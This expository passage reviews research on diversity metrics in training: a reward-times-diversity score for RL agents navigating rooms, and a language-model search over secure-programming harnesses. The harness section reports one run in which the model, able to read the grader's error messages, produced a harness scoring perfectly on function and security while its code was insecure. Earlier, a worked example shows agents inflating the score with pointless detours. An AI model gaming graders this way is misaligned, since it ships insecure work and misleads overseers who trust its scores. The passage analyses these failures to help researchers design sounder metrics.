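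Reinforcement learning often makes an agent repeat a few successful behaviours and forget the others it knew. Hamid and colleagues therefore score attempts in sets of four from the same starting point:

score = average reward × diversity.

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In the experiments, agents move through rooms to carry out instructions such as picking up a key. Diversity is the share of attempts that visit different sets of rooms, or 0 if all four visit the same rooms.

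Adding reward and diversity can give random behavior the same score as partial success. For example, one policy (a rule by which an agent chooses its actions) wanders at random, so its four attempts all differ and all fail. Another policy succeeds in half of its attempts and uses two different routes. The sum is 0 + 1 = 1 for the first policy and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the second. Multiplying reward by diversity instead gives 0 and 0.25.

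The product still rewards some failures, as other sets of four show.

| Four attempts | Average reward | Diversity | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All succeed, by one route | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All succeed, by two routes | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Three succeed by one route, one fails elsewhere | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| One succeeds, three fail in different ways | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

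All four attempts in a set receive the same training signal, so the failed attempt in the third set becomes more likely if 0.375 is above the average for sets from that starting point. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because an unusual failed attempt may lead to a new solution later. They prove, in a simplified setting, that mixed sets of successes and failures can become more likely. The first row shows the drawback, as perfect success by a single route scores no better than random wandering.

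Successful agents can also inflate the product of reward and diversity with harmless variation, although multiplying by reward removes the incentive for variation that ruins the task. The reward for reaching the goal at step t is 1 − 0.5t/100, so an agent that arrives at step 40 gets 0.8. Suppose four attempts follow the same 40-step route, and then three of them each add a pointless ten-step detour into a different room. The rewards for those three fall to 0.75, but diversity rises from 0 to 1, so the score rises from 0 to about 0.76. Four different 40-step routes would score 0.8, only slightly more.

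The method worked well in practice, though the best baseline was slightly ahead on two of the five tasks. On "Goto", the agent succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 73% for the better of two standard methods. On "Pickup", it succeeded in 63%, compared with 40% for the standard method, or 56% when the standard method was given an exploration bonus.

Two further results suggest that the diversity was functional. When agents had many attempts at each task, those trained by standard methods solved fewer tasks than before training, while those trained by the new method solved at least as many at almost every number of attempts. When Hamid and colleagues moved the agents to unfamiliar starting points, the new method had a 61% success rate on "Goto", compared with 41% for the best alternative. However, the new method also started extra attempts from the middle of earlier ones, so the comparison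 doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity term. The agents were also small and their worlds simple, which makes it easy to define what counts as a different route. Hamid and colleagues note that designing such a measure can be difficult elsewhere.

### Monitoring a score instead of optimising it

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) faced that difficulty in *Harmony Harness*. A harness is the software around a language model that makes it an agent, including its prompts, tools and checks. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite harnesses for secure programming, and scored each one on whether its code worked and whether it resisted attacks. Searches like this often reward candidates for having different code, to keep them from becoming alike.

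Yu and colleagues measured the distance between harnesses by the overlap in their words, lines and code structure. They had scores for 31 of the 137 variants they collected. Across the 465 pairs of scored variants, the correlation between distance in code and distance in scores was 0.03. Some pairs that counted as identical had scores up to 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of distinct harnesses ranged from 112 to 9, depending on how much difference they required.

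Much of the variation was cosmetic. The average distance was 0.42 for words and 0.43 for lines, but only 0.16 for structure, which ignores rewording. Even structural distance didn't predict differences in scores any better than word or line distance did.

This is good evidence against using code distance as a proxy, but the 31 scored variants aren't a random sample, because they had survived long enough to be tested. Overall scores are also a poor measure of how differently two harnesses behave, because two that each solve half the tasks could solve the same half or opposite halves. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing which tasks each harness solves or which tools it uses.

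Yu and colleagues use their combined diversity index as "a diagnostic, not an objective", because rewriting text at random would raise it. They compute it after the search, so it can't influence which harnesses survive. The search instead keeps several harnesses, each the best so far for a different balance between working code and security. As they acknowledge, this doesn't guarantee different behaviour, since one harness could be best for several balances.

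Optimising task scores directly is also risky. In one run, the language model could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any rewrite that didn't reduce the share of working code. The resulting harness scored 100% for both function and security on the 30 tasks used in the search, but its code was not secure. Tests of functional diversity also need tasks that had no influence on training or selection.

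Keeping a diversity metric out of training protects it from this kind of pressure, but the metric can then only reveal a collapse, not help training produce the missing features or experts. That loss can be large. Yunis's CKA penalty improved image ensembles by about six points, and routers without any balancing often collapse onto a few experts.

The case for using a metric in training is strongest when a low score reliably indicates a failure and the reward stops once the failure is gone. VICReg's variance term, for example, falls to zero once every unit varies enough. An uncapped reward for effective rank continues to favour higher rank long after any collapse is over, when a higher score is much weaker evidence of a better network. If a metric must stay in the objective, a different one can be used for monitoring. Yunis, for example, penalised the similarity of activations and checked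 the similarity of gradients.

Selecting training runs by a monitored score also optimises that score, though more weakly than training on it directly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, whereas gradient descent can push the score as far as the weights allow. Researchers who repeatedly adjust their settings to raise a monitored score gradually turn it into an objective. Yu and colleagues suggest recording diversity after every round of the search, alongside the scores on held-out tasks, but not using it for selection.
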